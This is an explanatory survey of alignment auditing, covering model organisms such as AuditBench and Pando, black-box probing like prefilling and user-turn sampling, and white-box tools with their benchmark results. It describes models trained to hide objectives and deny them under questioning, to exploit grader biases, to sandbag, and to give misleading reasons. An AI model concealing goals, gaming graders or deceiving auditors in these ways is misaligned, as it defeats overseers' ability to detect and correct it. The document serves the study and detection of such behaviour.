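# Which Hidden Dispositions of Language Models Are Hard to Find with White-Box Tools but Easy to Find by Black-Box Probing

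## What are hidden dispositions, and how do auditors look for them?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers train it first on a very large set of documents and then on conversations, until it reliably replies as a helpful assistant would. During training it also acquires tendencies that nobody wrote down as rules, which may include flattering users or preferring one supplier's products to another's. Such a tendency is a disposition if it is stable, meaning that the model consistently behaves the same way under the same conditions.

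Alignment auditing is the search for dispositions that a developer does not want or does not know about. The auditor may be a person or another language model. In black-box probing, the auditor works only with the model's inputs and outputs. White-box tools give access to the numbers inside the model: the weights, which are fixed by training, and the activations, which the model computes afresh for every piece of text. A developer can use both approaches, but an outside customer can usually use only black-box probing.

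A disposition can be hidden because ordinary use rarely brings it out. Suppose a model inserts an error into one kind of spreadsheet formula, and one conversation in 200 asks for such a formula. The request is the trigger, the condition in the input that brings out the disposition. Suppose also that the error appears in 60 per cent of replies to such requests. This is the expression rate, the share of responses to trigger prompts in which the disposition appears. The error then appears in three of every thousand conversations overall, and an auditor who reads 500 random conversations has about a 22 per cent chance of never seeing it.

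A disposition can also be hidden because the model denies it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) say that a model has an objective if it behaves consistently with pursuing that objective across a wide variety of settings, including settings absent from its training. The objective is hidden if the model generally does not disclose it when asked. This definition is purely behavioural and does not require the model to represent the objective internally, so it does not settle how much a white-box tool could find.

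Rarity and denial can occur separately. A model may flatter in nearly every reply and still answer no when a user asks whether it flatters. Another may describe its odd behaviour freely, but only when asked about spreadsheets. A denial also isn't necessarily a lie, since training can instil a habit without changing what the model writes about itself.

### Model organisms

An auditor who finds nothing in a commercial model cannot tell whether the method failed or there was nothing to find. Researchers therefore build model organisms, which are models trained to have a known disposition. Much of the recent work uses *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 56 models with implanted behaviours. Its main models all start from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which has public weights, and play a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4.

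One way to implant a behaviour is transcript distillation, which means training a model on conversations that show the behaviour. For each behaviour, Sheshadri and colleagues had one language model devise 3,000 scenarios, including borderline ones in which the behaviour should not appear. A second model, told to act as PRISM-4 with that behaviour, played the assistant in those scenarios. The team added 3,000 everyday conversations so that the trained model would behave normally on most inputs. The model being trained learns only from the assistant's side of the transcripts. The data need not state the behaviour as a rule, and the model has to pick up the pattern from the examples.

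Synthetic document fine-tuning instead trains a model on descriptions of the behaviour. One language model writes a fictional background story, in which researchers discover the behaviour in a model called PRISM-4, and about ten key facts. Another turns this material into 40,000 invented documents that describe PRISM-4 in the third person. The target model is trained on these documents much as it was earlier trained on web pages. When a system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation, then identifies it as PRISM-4, it behaves as the documents describe.

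Researchers have to check that last step each time. Apollo Research's *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* (2026) describes a "saliency problem", in which a model can recall an implanted fact when asked directly but doesn't act on it in a task where it matters. Its remedies include leaving ordinary web text out of the training mix and writing the documents to be closer to the test situation. Both make the implanted fact more prominent, and probably less like something the model absorbed in ordinary training.

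A third route is preference training, in which the model learns from judgments of its answers rather than by imitating texts. Marks and colleagues combined it with training on synthetic documents about reward models, the automatic graders that stand in for human raters during training. The model learned from these documents that reward models have 52 biases, such as overrating recipes that contain chocolate. The team then trained it to exploit 47 of them, first on demonstrations and then by reinforcement learning against a simulated grader that had those biases. They held back the other five to test whether the model had learned to please graders in general or only to exploit the biases it was trained on. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, later released a public copy of the model for others to practise on.

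Many model organisms admit their behaviour when first asked, which makes them poor tests of auditing methods, so they are also trained not to confess. For AuditBench, an automated attacker tried to extract admissions from a stand-in for PRISM-4, and another model rewrote the confessing replies to remove the admissions. In the milder version of the training, the model organism learns to imitate the cleaned replies. The stronger version uses Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a form of preference training that takes separate good and bad examples. The cleaned replies count as good and the original confessions as bad. Both versions mix in further demonstrations of the behaviour so that the model does not lose it while learning to hide it. Marks and colleagues concede that such deliberate training may be unrealistic. A commercial model that hid something would presumably have learned to do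 so in some other way.

### Black-box methods

The simplest method is to chat with the model. The auditor writes a system prompt and a message, reads the reply, and continues for as many turns as seem useful. The auditor has to work out whether an odd reply is due to a disposition or to chance in sampling, or is a reasonable response to the request. For example, a model that praises a poem may be flattering the poet, or the poem may be good. The auditor can help separate these explanations by repeating the question with small changes and by asking it of a model without the suspected disposition.

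The other techniques depend on how chat models receive a conversation. The model gets it as one long text, with special markers where the system prompt, the user's turn and the assistant's turn begin. Someone who controls that raw text can do things that a chat window does not allow.

Prefilling means writing the first words of the assistant's answer and letting the model continue. The auditor might open the reply with "One thing I never tell users is that" and read how the model finishes the sentence. This can bypass a refusal, because a model usually refuses in its opening words, and the auditor has already written those. The result is hard to interpret, however, because a model with no secret will also finish the sentence. The auditor needs to see the same content return under different openings, and ideally to see it missing from a comparison model.

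Marks and colleagues introduced user-turn sampling, in which the auditor ends the input just after the marker that opens the user's turn, and the model invents a user and writes their request. The idea is that concealment training changes what the model writes as the assistant but may not change how it represents users. The message usually hints at the kind of conversation the model saw in training rather than describing a behaviour, so the auditor must guess what the assistant did in those conversations, then return to chat to test the guess.

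Raw text completion drops the markers. The model gets a fragment of plain text and continues it as it would continue a web page. Sheshadri and colleagues used just the word "Dear" as the prompt in one of the quick checks they ran on their tools. The completion may be a letter, a product notice or a piece of fiction, and most of it will have nothing to do with any disposition. The auditor has to notice which themes come up more often than they would in general web text.

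Automated multi-turn auditors conduct the conversation with the target model. Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, starts from short seed instructions that describe a situation worth testing. An auditor model expands each seed into a conversation with the target, and a judge model scores the transcript for concerning or bizarre behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran Petri's 106 default seeds three times on each target, for up to 15 turns per conversation, and kept the 50 highest-scoring transcripts. A person or model still has to read the high-scoring transcripts and identify the pattern. The method is also limited by its seeds, because it doesn't test scenarios that nobody wrote.

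All of these techniques can run inside a scaffolded tool, in which a second model writes many varied inputs, the target answers each one, and the auditor receives all the inputs and outputs. The versions in AuditBench produce 20 or 100 scenarios per call and accept a hint about what to explore. The auditor there is an investigator agent, a language model that examines the target with a given set of tools and reports what it found.

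### White-box methods

A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers and revises that list layer by layer. The list at a given layer and token is called an activation, written as a vector h. After the last layer, a fixed table of weights called the unembedding matrix, W, converts the final h into a score for every token the model could write next.

The logit lens applies that conversion early. The auditor multiplies h from a middle layer by W to rank the words that the model would favour if it stopped computing there. Sheshadri and colleagues did this at layer 50, on 50 generic questions. They kept only the positions where the early ranking differed sharply from the final one, reasoning that a word that ranks high at the middle layer but not at the end may be one that the model suppresses. This produces a list of separate words, and the auditor has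 to work out what connects them.

A sparse autoencoder offers a richer vocabulary. It is a separate network, trained to rebuild each activation as a weighted sum of learned directions,

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

in which nearly all the weights a are zero. Each direction d is a feature, and ideally each feature corresponds to one concept. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. The input to the tool is an activation and the output is a short list of labels with strengths. Two gaps remain for the auditor. The label may be wrong or too broad, and a feature for, say, government regulation may be active because the model has a view on regulation or merely because the prompt mentions a law. Coverage is uneven too, so a missing feature proves little.

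Steering vectors change the model's computation instead of reading it. The auditor runs the model on two contrasting texts, such as one honest and one deceptive, and subtracts one activation from the other. During generation, the auditor adds a multiple of this difference v to the activations, so that h becomes h + αv, where α sets the strength. The output is text, and the tool in AuditBench returns a steered and an unsteered reply side by side. If α is large enough, the two replies will differ whether or not there is a hidden disposition, so the auditor has to establish whether the steered reply reveals one or shows something the steering created.

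A probe is a simple classifier that detects one property from a model's activations. The auditor collects examples with and without the property, records the activation vector h for each, and fits a weight vector w and an offset b so that the score w·h + b is high for examples with the property and low for those without it. The probe needs little enough compute to run on every token of new text, but the auditor must know in advance what to look for and have labelled examples of it. The auditor must also rule out that the probe is detecting some other difference between the two groups, such as topic or length.

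An activation oracle removes the need for a new classifier per question. It is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In the design of Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, the prompt to the oracle contains the layer number, a row of placeholder tokens and a question in plain English. After the oracle's second layer, the procedure adds one of the target's activations v to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder:

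h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The double bars denote length, so the added vector has the same length as the activation it is added to, whatever its source. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about a system prompt from the activations of a conversation held under it, answering yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicting the words just before or after a stretch of activations. They used activations only from the original model, so the oracle has to generalise when an auditor uses it on a fine-tuned version.

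The answers sound well informed, so an auditor may trust them too easily. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) lists three problems to check for. An oracle may hallucinate specific details. Its answer may be so vague that it would fit any model. It may also succeed by text inversion, which means reconstructing the surrounding text from the activation and answering from that text. The auditor then learns nothing that wasn't already in the transcript. The paper recommends sampling several answers to the same question and keeping an answer only if most of the samples agree on it.

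Natural language autoencoders do without the question. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the idea as a round trip, from activation to text and back to activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build it from two copies of the target model. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one word of its prompt and writes a description of a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor, a copy cut off at the layer under study, sees only the description and has to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt vector,

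‖h − R(z)‖²

where z is the description and R the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with a better reconstruction as its reward. Before this stage both copies practise on text summaries that another model wrote. Early experiments without that practice sometimes ended in garbled text that the reconstructor could still decode.

The objective does not directly reward truth, and the descriptions can contain invented quotations and names. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading them for themes and giving more credit to a claim that recurs at several neighbouring tokens. An auditor can check claims about the input against the input text, but needs a second method for claims about what the model is planning or suspects, because there is no text to check them against. One option is to edit the description, convert both versions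 back into activations and steer the model with the difference. If the model's behaviour changes in line with the edit, the description captured something about the computation.

An auditor has to ask the oracle a good question, but the oracle can build a plausible guess from the question itself. The autoencoder doesn't take questions, so its few hundred words of output may be irrelevant to the audit.

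Model diffing compares a model with the version it was trained from, to find what changed. In the white-box form, the auditor runs both versions on the same prompt and subtracts one set of activations from the other. Whatever the two models share, including most of their response to the prompt, should drop out. The auditor then applies one of the other readouts to the difference. Karvonen and colleagues, for example, fed such differences to their oracle and asked it about them in words. Diffing requires the earlier version, which an outside auditor may not have. It also picks up everything that training changed, so the auditor has to separate the disposition from other changes, such as in tone or subject matter.

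### Methods that straddle the line

A method can be black-box and still require access that ordinary users lack. Prefilling is black-box by any definition based on inputs and outputs, since it changes only text. But an ordinary chat window doesn't let a user write the assistant's words, and a provider can disable prefilling in its API too. User-turn sampling and raw completion require even more access, because the auditor must control the turn markers. An auditor who has the weights on a local machine can use all three methods.

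An introspection adapter is a small add-on to a model's weights, trained to make the model describe its own behaviour when asked. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several hundred versions of one base model, each with a known behaviour, and trained a single adapter across all of them. A second round of training favoured accurate descriptions over invented ones. An auditor can attach the adapter to a new fine-tuned model from the same base, ask a general question about unusual habits and read the answer, without inspecting any activations. The method still requires access to the weights, and the model with the adapter attached is not quite the model under audit. As with an activation oracle, the auditor also has to decide whether an answer is a report or a hallucination.

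Natural language autoencoders are also hard to classify as white-box or black-box. They take activations as input, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the verbalizer a black box because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which part of the description. Auditors can inspect how a probe or a sparse autoencoder calculates its output from an activation.

### Four properties for sorting dispositions

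Dispositions vary in trigger conditionality, meaning that some appear in almost any conversation and others only when the input meets a condition. Shenoy and colleagues trained one model that brings up tidal pools in any context and another that introduces errors only when it is fixing spelling. They also trained models that do something odd in a small share of replies under no particular condition, so a rare behavior does not necessarily have a trigger.

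The next property is whether the disposition is a persona or a goal. A persona is a manner or character that shows in the model's replies, such as constant flattery. A goal is an outcome that the model's behaviour promotes by whatever means the situation offers. AuditBench contains a model that always flatters and another that steers conversations so that users become emotionally attached to it, and the two could easily produce the same sentence. Personas and goals lead to different behaviour when circumstances change. Marks and colleagues use this difference to test whether a model aims to please graders or has only learned certain habits that please them. A model with the goal will take up a new habit as soon as it reads that graders like it, whereas a model with only the habits will keep to the ones it has.

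Dispositions also differ in whether they are knowledge or values. Knowledge is something the model treats as true and that can be stated in a sentence, such as the secret word in the guessing-game models that Karvonen and colleagues examined. Those models give hints about the word but never write it. A value is a preference among outcomes or options, such as the slant towards Russian interests in one of the AuditBench models. Auditors can often check recovered knowledge against a single correct answer, but they have to infer a value from the model's choices, and several descriptions may fit the same choices.

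Finally, a disposition may be concentrated or distributed inside the model. It is concentrated if a few features or directions in the activations carry it, so that removing them would remove the behaviour, and distributed if many parts of the network each contribute a little. Either kind may show up in every reply or only very rarely. This property is the hardest of the four to establish because it requires white-box work, while auditors can at least guess the other three from behaviour.

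In a hypothetical case, a travel assistant recommends one airline, but only to users who mention a business trip. That mention is the disposition's trigger. The disposition counts as a goal if the assistant varies how it promotes the airline, such as by praising its lounges to one user and questioning a rival's punctuality to the next. It is a value because it ranks one airline above others without relying on any belief about which is better. If the developer introduced it with a few thousand narrow training conversations, it may well be concentrated, though only examining the model's internals could confirm that.

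The four properties are independent, so any one of these answers could change while the others stay the same. Without the trigger, the assistant would recommend the airline to everyone. If it talked like the airline's cabin crew whenever business came up, instead of recommending the airline, it would have a persona. If training had taught it the false belief that this airline is never late, the core of the disposition would be a piece of knowledge, and correcting the belief might end the recommendations. If it had learned the same preference from millions of travel reviews, the preference might be distributed.

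Real cases can combine several kinds of disposition. The grader-pleasing model of Marks and colleagues has invented knowledge about graders and uses it to pursue the goal of pleasing them. This goal produces dozens of smaller habits, many of which have their own trigger. For example, the model adds chocolate only when someone asks for a recipe. An auditor could find several of these habits, or even the knowledge behind them, without discovering the goal.

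## How can a test show that one method fails where the other succeeds?

Suppose an auditor runs a sparse autoencoder on the travel assistant that favours one airline, finds an active feature labelled with that airline's name, and reports the preference. The report is correct, but it doesn't show that the auditor needed a white-box tool. The auditor might have reached the same conclusion by asking for twenty business itineraries and counting how often each airline appeared.

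If prompting alone can recover a behaviour, a white-box tool may succeed only because it is better at eliciting what the model would have revealed in its text anyway. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this the elicitation confounder. A comparison can also mislead in the other direction, when a black-box method wins only because it sent the model many more prompts.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports a clear case of the confounder among tools that put activations into words. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), one such tool, trains a language model to answer questions about activations, much as an activation oracle does. The test questions asked for facts about something named in the input, such as a country's currency. The researchers also put these questions to an ordinary copy of the model,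 given the input text but no activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, the ordinary copy and LIT both answered 64 per cent correctly on average. With Ministral 8B, the ordinary copy scored 68 per cent and LIT 61. The researchers also trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, and answers based on that reconstruction were about as good as LIT's on most tasks. High scores on such questions therefore do not show that a tool reads anything beyond the input.

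### Conditions of a fair comparison

A fair test scores a tool by what it adds. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), for example, measures how much each tool improves on a predictor that works without it. The difference is informative only if the predictors with and without the tool may send the model the same number of queries. In a personal recap of *Pando*, one of the benchmark's creators criticises AuditBench on this point. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues ran Petri on each model with 106 different seed instructions but took the sparse autoencoder's readings from 50 fixed prompts. The recap's writer accepts that such an unequal comparison may be justifiable in practice, where auditors use each tool as best they can. But the comparison leaves open whether the losing tool lacked information about the model or had too few inputs to work with.

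The black-box and white-box auditors also need the same prior information. An auditor who knows that a model hides a preference between suppliers can write much better prompts than one who knows only that something may be wrong. The same knowledge helps an auditor with white-box tools decide which of several hundred feature labels to take seriously.

A behaviour that appears in most replies is easier to find by any method than one that appears in a few, which complicates comparisons across models. To control for this, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, adjusted their training until nearly all versions of a behaviour appeared at a rate within six percentage points of the reference version's.

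A test should also penalise false positives. The investigator agent in AuditBench submits ten guesses and succeeds if any of them is right, even if the other nine are wrong. An auditor who had the list of 14 possible behaviours could pick ten at random and succeed 71 per cent of the time. The agent has no such list, but the rule still favours tools that suggest many different possibilities. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) used a stricter rule in a contest to find models that deliberately underperform on tests. To win outright, the auditing team had to give every such model at least a 90 per cent probability of being one, and every normal model no more than 50 per cent. Normal models are particularly important as controls for white-box tools, because these tools can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights.

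### How Pando separates the two kinds of method

Zhong and colleagues designed Pando around these problems. They trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. Each copy learned one rule for one task: deciding whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request violates a policy. Every input has ten fields. For a car, five have two possible values (such as Toyota or BMW for the brand) and five are numbers, such as price and fuel economy.

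The rule is a decision tree, a branching series of tests that ends in yes or no, and it uses between one and four of the ten fields. A one-field rule might be to buy any car that does at most 32 miles per gallon. The team trained each model on 100,000 examples in about 1,000 phrasings and kept it only if it followed its rule on more than 95 per cent of new inputs. The disposition therefore shows in nearly every answer, and the team knows exactly what it is.

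The explanation varies between models. A third of the models learned to follow each answer with a true reason, such as "yes, because logging = Off". Another third learned to answer only yes or no. The rest learned to give a confident but misleading reason, drawn from a second decision tree that shares no fields with the real one. This let the researchers set in advance how much an auditor would learn by prompting for a reason.

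In the test, an investigator agent receives ten random inputs with the tested model's decisions. It may also receive the output of one tool run on the same inputs. GPT-5.1 writes down the rule that seems to fit, and GPT-4.1 uses that rule to predict the decisions on 90 further inputs. The score is the share of these predictions that match the tested model's decisions. Always predicting the decision that was more common in the first ten examples gives a score of about 48 per cent.

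The black-box baseline gets the ten decisions and nothing else. The prefilling agent also sees how the model continues the words "yes, because" or "no, because". Among the white-box tools are the logit lens, a sparse autoencoder, and a readout that finds the words whose input vectors most resemble an activation. Circuit tracing draws a graph of how features influence one another on the way from the input to the answer. Gradient attribution measures how strongly a small change to each input word would affect the decision. If Δ is the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no", and e is the vector that represents a word at the input, the word's importance is

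‖∂Δ / ∂e‖

and a field's importance is the sum over its words. Relevance patching (RelP) is a variant that changes some of the rules for tracing the decision back to the input.

Zhong and colleagues also included a black-box program that uses no language model. It samples 200,000 decision trees, discards those that conflict with the ten known decisions, and takes a vote among the rest. Unlike the agents, the program is built on the fact that the hidden rule is a decision tree.

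The table gives average accuracy in per cent over 240 models in each column. The 90 per cent confidence intervals extend about two points on either side.

| Added to the ten decisions | No explanation | Faithful explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Prefilling | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradient attribution | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
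| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Word similarity | 74.6 | 73.5 | 75.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Tree search (knows the rule type) | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

When the explanations were faithful, prefilling did at least as well as every white-box tool, though its lead over relevance patching was small and the intervals overlap. When the explanations were misleading, prefilling fell below the baseline, and the decoy fields appeared in the agent's rules more often than chance would predict. The two gradient methods added roughly 3 to 5 points when explanations were absent or misleading. The logit lens, the sparse autoencoder and circuit tracing gave no reliable gain in any condition.

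The gradient methods were better at finding the right fields than at recovering the whole rule. Zhong and colleagues scored the fields that each agent named with F1, which falls when an agent names wrong fields or misses right ones. Without explanations, relevance patching scored 78.4 per cent and the baseline 61.6, a far wider gap than in accuracy. The agent often identified a relevant field, such as price, but not the cut-off. For rules with four fields, every method's accuracy was between 57 and 61 per cent, though relevance patching identified many more of the fields. Its lead over the baseline in accuracy was largest, at about 10 points, when only three decisions were known instead of ten.

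The tree search complicates the result because, without using the model's internals, it nearly matches gradient attribution when there is no explanation and relevance patching when the explanation is misleading. Knowing the form of the rule thus helped almost as much as access to the gradients. Gradient attribution also requires prior knowledge, because the auditor must know which output to trace back. That is easy when every answer is yes or no, but in an open-ended audit the auditor usually doesn't know which words of a reply express the disposition.

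The faithful condition is also limited because only the prefilling agent saw the explanations. The experiment therefore compares prompting with white-box tools but doesn't test what the tools would add to a good explanation. On models trained without explanations, a coding agent spent about 25 hours testing 78 variants, including combinations of prefilling with relevance patching. The best beat relevance patching alone by one or two points, mostly within the margin of error.

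### An upper limit on the gain

Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on how much any white-box tool can add. Let D be the known inputs and decisions, V the explanation that prompting produces, and W the tool's output. X is a new input and Y the model's decision on it. Acc* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor with the information in brackets, which also sees X. Then

0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

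The term I is the conditional mutual information. It measures how much the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the decision for someone who already has D, V and X. It is in nats here because the logarithms are natural.

The left-hand inequality holds because a predictor can ignore the tool. For the right-hand inequality, the best predictor answers yes whenever yes is more likely than no, so the tool can help only by changing the probability of yes. The gain in accuracy cannot exceed the average size of that change. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits the average change to the square root of half the information.

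A gain of 5 points in accuracy requires at least 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 nats of information. This is very little compared with the 0.693 nats needed to settle a question with two equally likely answers. The requirement grows with the square of the gain, so 10 points require at least 0.02 nats. But having that much information doesn't guarantee the gain. If a predictor gives yes a probability of 80 per cent and the tool moves it to 75 or 85, the answer is still yes and the accuracy is no higher.

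A white-box tool cannot improve a prediction if the transcript already determines the answer. Once a model has truthfully explained that it buys every car that gets at most 32 miles per gallon, its decision on the next car follows from the explanation, and I is zero. I is also zero if the auditor can run the model on the new input. A white-box tool can therefore improve such predictions only when queries are limited, and a test without a query limit may show nothing about the tool.

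The bound applies to an ideal predictor, and GPT-5.1 is not one. A tool can raise a real agent's score by drawing attention to a pattern already present in the ten decisions. Some of the gain from gradients may come from this, since the tree search extracted more information from the same decisions than the baseline agent did.

### What the readouts track

To find out why most of the white-box tools failed, Zhong and colleagues analysed 80 of the car-buying models. They used each tool to score the five two-valued fields on every query. For the logit lens, the score was how strongly the readout favoured the field's name. For the sparse autoencoders, it was the combined strength of the features whose labels mention the field. They then calculated how much of the variation in scores came from which field was scored, what value it had, and whether the hidden rule used it.

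With the logit lens, the field's identity explained 46.8 per cent of the variation, and its role in the rule explained a further 2.3 per cent. Relevance patching showed the opposite pattern, with 3.4 per cent for identity and 55.5 per cent for role. Plain gradient attribution gave 5.3 and 19.0 per cent. One way of ranking sparse autoencoder features gave 32.9 per cent for identity and only 0.2 per cent for role. The main comparison ranked these features by gradient instead, which avoided the bias towards particular fields but also gave almost no information about the rule.

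In one sparse autoencoder readout, an average of 123 feature labels mentioned the car's condition when the rule depended on it, and 110 when the rule ignored it. None mentioned colour in either case. An auditor would see condition near the top of the list for almost every model, simply because the input describes a new or used car. Relevance patching gave fuel economy an average score of 18.1 when the rule used it and 3.4 when it didn't.

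Most of the readouts therefore track what the model represents about its input, whereas gradients track what affects its decision. Li and colleagues found a similar problem in tools that verbalise activations, which can score well by recovering the input text. The advantage of gradients in Pando may not carry over to other cases, according to the recap, because each field in Pando corresponds to a few identifiable words. A preference that depends on the tone of a whole conversation would have no such set of words over which to sum gradients. The sparse autoencoders came from the original Gemma model, and the team did not adapt them to the fine-tuned copies.

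### What retraining the models changed

According to the recap, Pando's negative results deserve more trust than its positive ones, because a tool that fails in such a simple setting probably isn't ready for a real audit. This assumes that the models were otherwise sound. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, examined 80 of the released models, all car-buying models without explanations, and found that training had damaged them. On MT-Bench, a test in which a language model grades replies to varied requests, they scored 85.7 per cent of what the original Gemma model did, and those with four-field rules scored about 80 per cent. The models' reasoning on maths problems had also changed enough that a judge could distinguish it from the original model's about 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

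Wang and colleagues then trained new copies of the model on the same 80 rules with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. The new copies had to follow their rules as accurately as the old ones. They kept about 94 per cent of the original model's chat quality, and their reasoning was much harder to tell apart from the original model's.

The team reran nine of Pando's methods on both sets, five times each, because results vary between runs. On one model with a three-field rule, the accuracy of relevance patching ranged from 47 to 87 per cent over five runs. The clearest result was for the logit lens, whose accuracy tended to improve more where retraining had restored more of a model's general knowledge and chat quality. Changes in four measures of model quality accounted for 25 per cent of the variation in the lens's improvement, beyond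 what the depth of the tree explained. Circuit tracing showed a weaker link that depended on individual models, and no other method showed a link that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

In one of these models, the decision depended mainly on the brand, and the answer was usually no for a BMW. After retraining, the agent's accuracy with the logit lens rose from 56 to 76 per cent. On the six queries where a BMW led to no, brand names appeared 13 times among the layers' top ten words before retraining and 64 times after. On the two queries where a BMW led to yes, brand names disappeared from the readout after retraining. For this model at least, the lens's output now reflected the decision as well as the input.

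A simpler explanation would be that some rules are easier than others. Among the released models, better chat quality went with higher accuracy for nearly every method, even for the baseline agent, which sees only ten correct decisions and so cannot benefit from good chat. Wang and colleagues traced this correlation to the rules. For instance, ten of the 20 two-field trees depend on a single field. Such rules are easier to guess, and learning them does less harm to the model. When the team controlled for this, the correlation among the released models disappeared. The comparison before and after retraining avoids the problem because each rule stays the same.

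Zhong and colleagues had tried to rule out a related objection by mixing general text into the training of some models, and the logit lens and sparse autoencoders still did not reliably beat the baseline. But Wang and colleagues tested six of those mixed models and found that their chat quality was 19 to 38 per cent below the original model's, and lower than that of the models trained without general text. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about models that have kept their general abilities.

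Pando's failure to find anything with the logit lens now seems due to these particular models as much as to the lens. Wang and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational, and it doesn't establish that the lens would beat black-box probing across a set of well-preserved models. They also reran the methods only on models trained without explanations. Their results don't improve the case for the sparse autoencoder, whose accuracy had no reliable link to model quality.

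The advantage of gradients has better support, because their scores clearly separate the fields that decide the answer from those that don't. The size of that advantage is less certain, because relevance patching tended to gain less, or do worse, where chat quality recovered most. This link was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The success of prefilling with faithful explanations is the least affected, since poor chat quality would, if anything, make prompting less effective.

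## Which implanted behaviours separated the methods in direct comparisons?

In Pando, the investigator always knows that the disposition will show in a yes-or-no answer. AuditBench is closer to a real audit because the investigator examines a general-purpose chat model and knows only that it has some unwanted habit. Its 56 models cover 14 behaviours, with four versions for each. Sheshadri and colleagues made the four versions by combining either transcript distillation or synthetic document fine-tuning with either the milder or the stronger training against confession.

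The investigator agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, and can always chat with the target. The baseline configuration offers nothing else. Each of the other 12 configurations adds one tool:

- a black-box tool without scaffolding (prefilling, user-turn sampling, raw text completion or a set of Petri transcripts);
- a scaffolded version of prefilling, user-turn sampling or text completion;
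- a white-box tool (the logit lens, a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or one of two steering vectors, of which one pushes the model towards honesty and the other towards the kind of reply that prefilling produces).

The agent is instructed to keep several hypotheses open and test each by changing one detail of a prompt at a time. A stronger model judges the agent's final guesses and rejects vague descriptions. The team ran every configuration 16 times on every model, which gives 896 runs per configuration and 11,648 in total. The averages are therefore fairly stable, but results for a single model are much less certain. If the agent succeeds in 8 of 16 runs, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28 to 72 per cent.

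### Success rates by tool and by training

The agent found the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs with plain chat. Scaffolded text completion raised the rate to 58.0 per cent, scaffolded user-turn sampling to 53.2 and scaffolded prefilling to 51.6. The rate fell to 22.3 per cent with the honesty steering vector.

The black-box tools without scaffolding did no better than plain chat. Scaffolding gives the agent no extra access to the target, so its gain must come mostly from the number and variety of inputs the second model writes, not from the sampling technique alone.

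The white-box tools did not have the same help, which adds to the imbalance that the recap of Pando criticises. The logit lens, the sparse autoencoder and the activation oracle take no instructions from the agent, and most of their 50 fixed prompts ask the model about its secrets or hidden goals. In a like-for-like test, a second model would write 100 inputs on a theme the agent chose, and the white-box tools would read the activations on all of them.

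The models' training affected the agent's success rate at least as much as the choice of tool did. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on document-trained models with the milder concealment training, but in 22.2 per cent on transcript-trained models with the stronger concealment training. The white-box tools' average also varied with the training, and at worst it was 3.5 points below plain chat for document-trained models and 3.8 points below for transcript-trained ones. The scaffolded black-box tools beat the white-box tools even where the white-box tools did best.

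The hardest group was the 14 transcript-trained models with the stronger concealment training. On these models, nine of the 12 tools scored below plain chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. Both kinds of method largely failed, at least when this agent used them. The scaffolded tools lead in the overall average because of their scores on the other three groups.

Older summaries of AuditBench give somewhat different figures because of a fault in the data for the stronger concealment training. On average, 11.2 per cent of the training pairs gave the model a user's message to imitate instead of an assistant's reply. Models trained on these pairs sometimes continued past the end of their answer and invented the user's response. Sheshadri and colleagues found such invented turns in about a fifth of the audit transcripts they checked, nearly all from models with the stronger training.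 They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. In the worst-affected model, which grows more and more enthusiastic, the share of replies with an invented turn dropped from 66.3 to 0.6 per cent.

The correction barely changed the baseline, which was about 37 per cent in the team's March 2026 summary. The correction may matter more for other researchers who used the first release, since the fault could have caused some of the odd behaviour they saw.

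### The 14 behaviours

A low score for one behaviour is weak evidence about a tool if the model hardly shows that behaviour. All 56 models scored above the original Llama model on scenarios designed to bring out their behaviours. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) applied a stricter check to 13 smaller AuditBench models, which the benchmark's makers had built from Qwen3-14B with transcripts and the stronger concealment training. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its replies to trigger prompts. It also had to show it more often than the original Qwen model, with the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference above 20 percentage points. Seven models passed and six failed.

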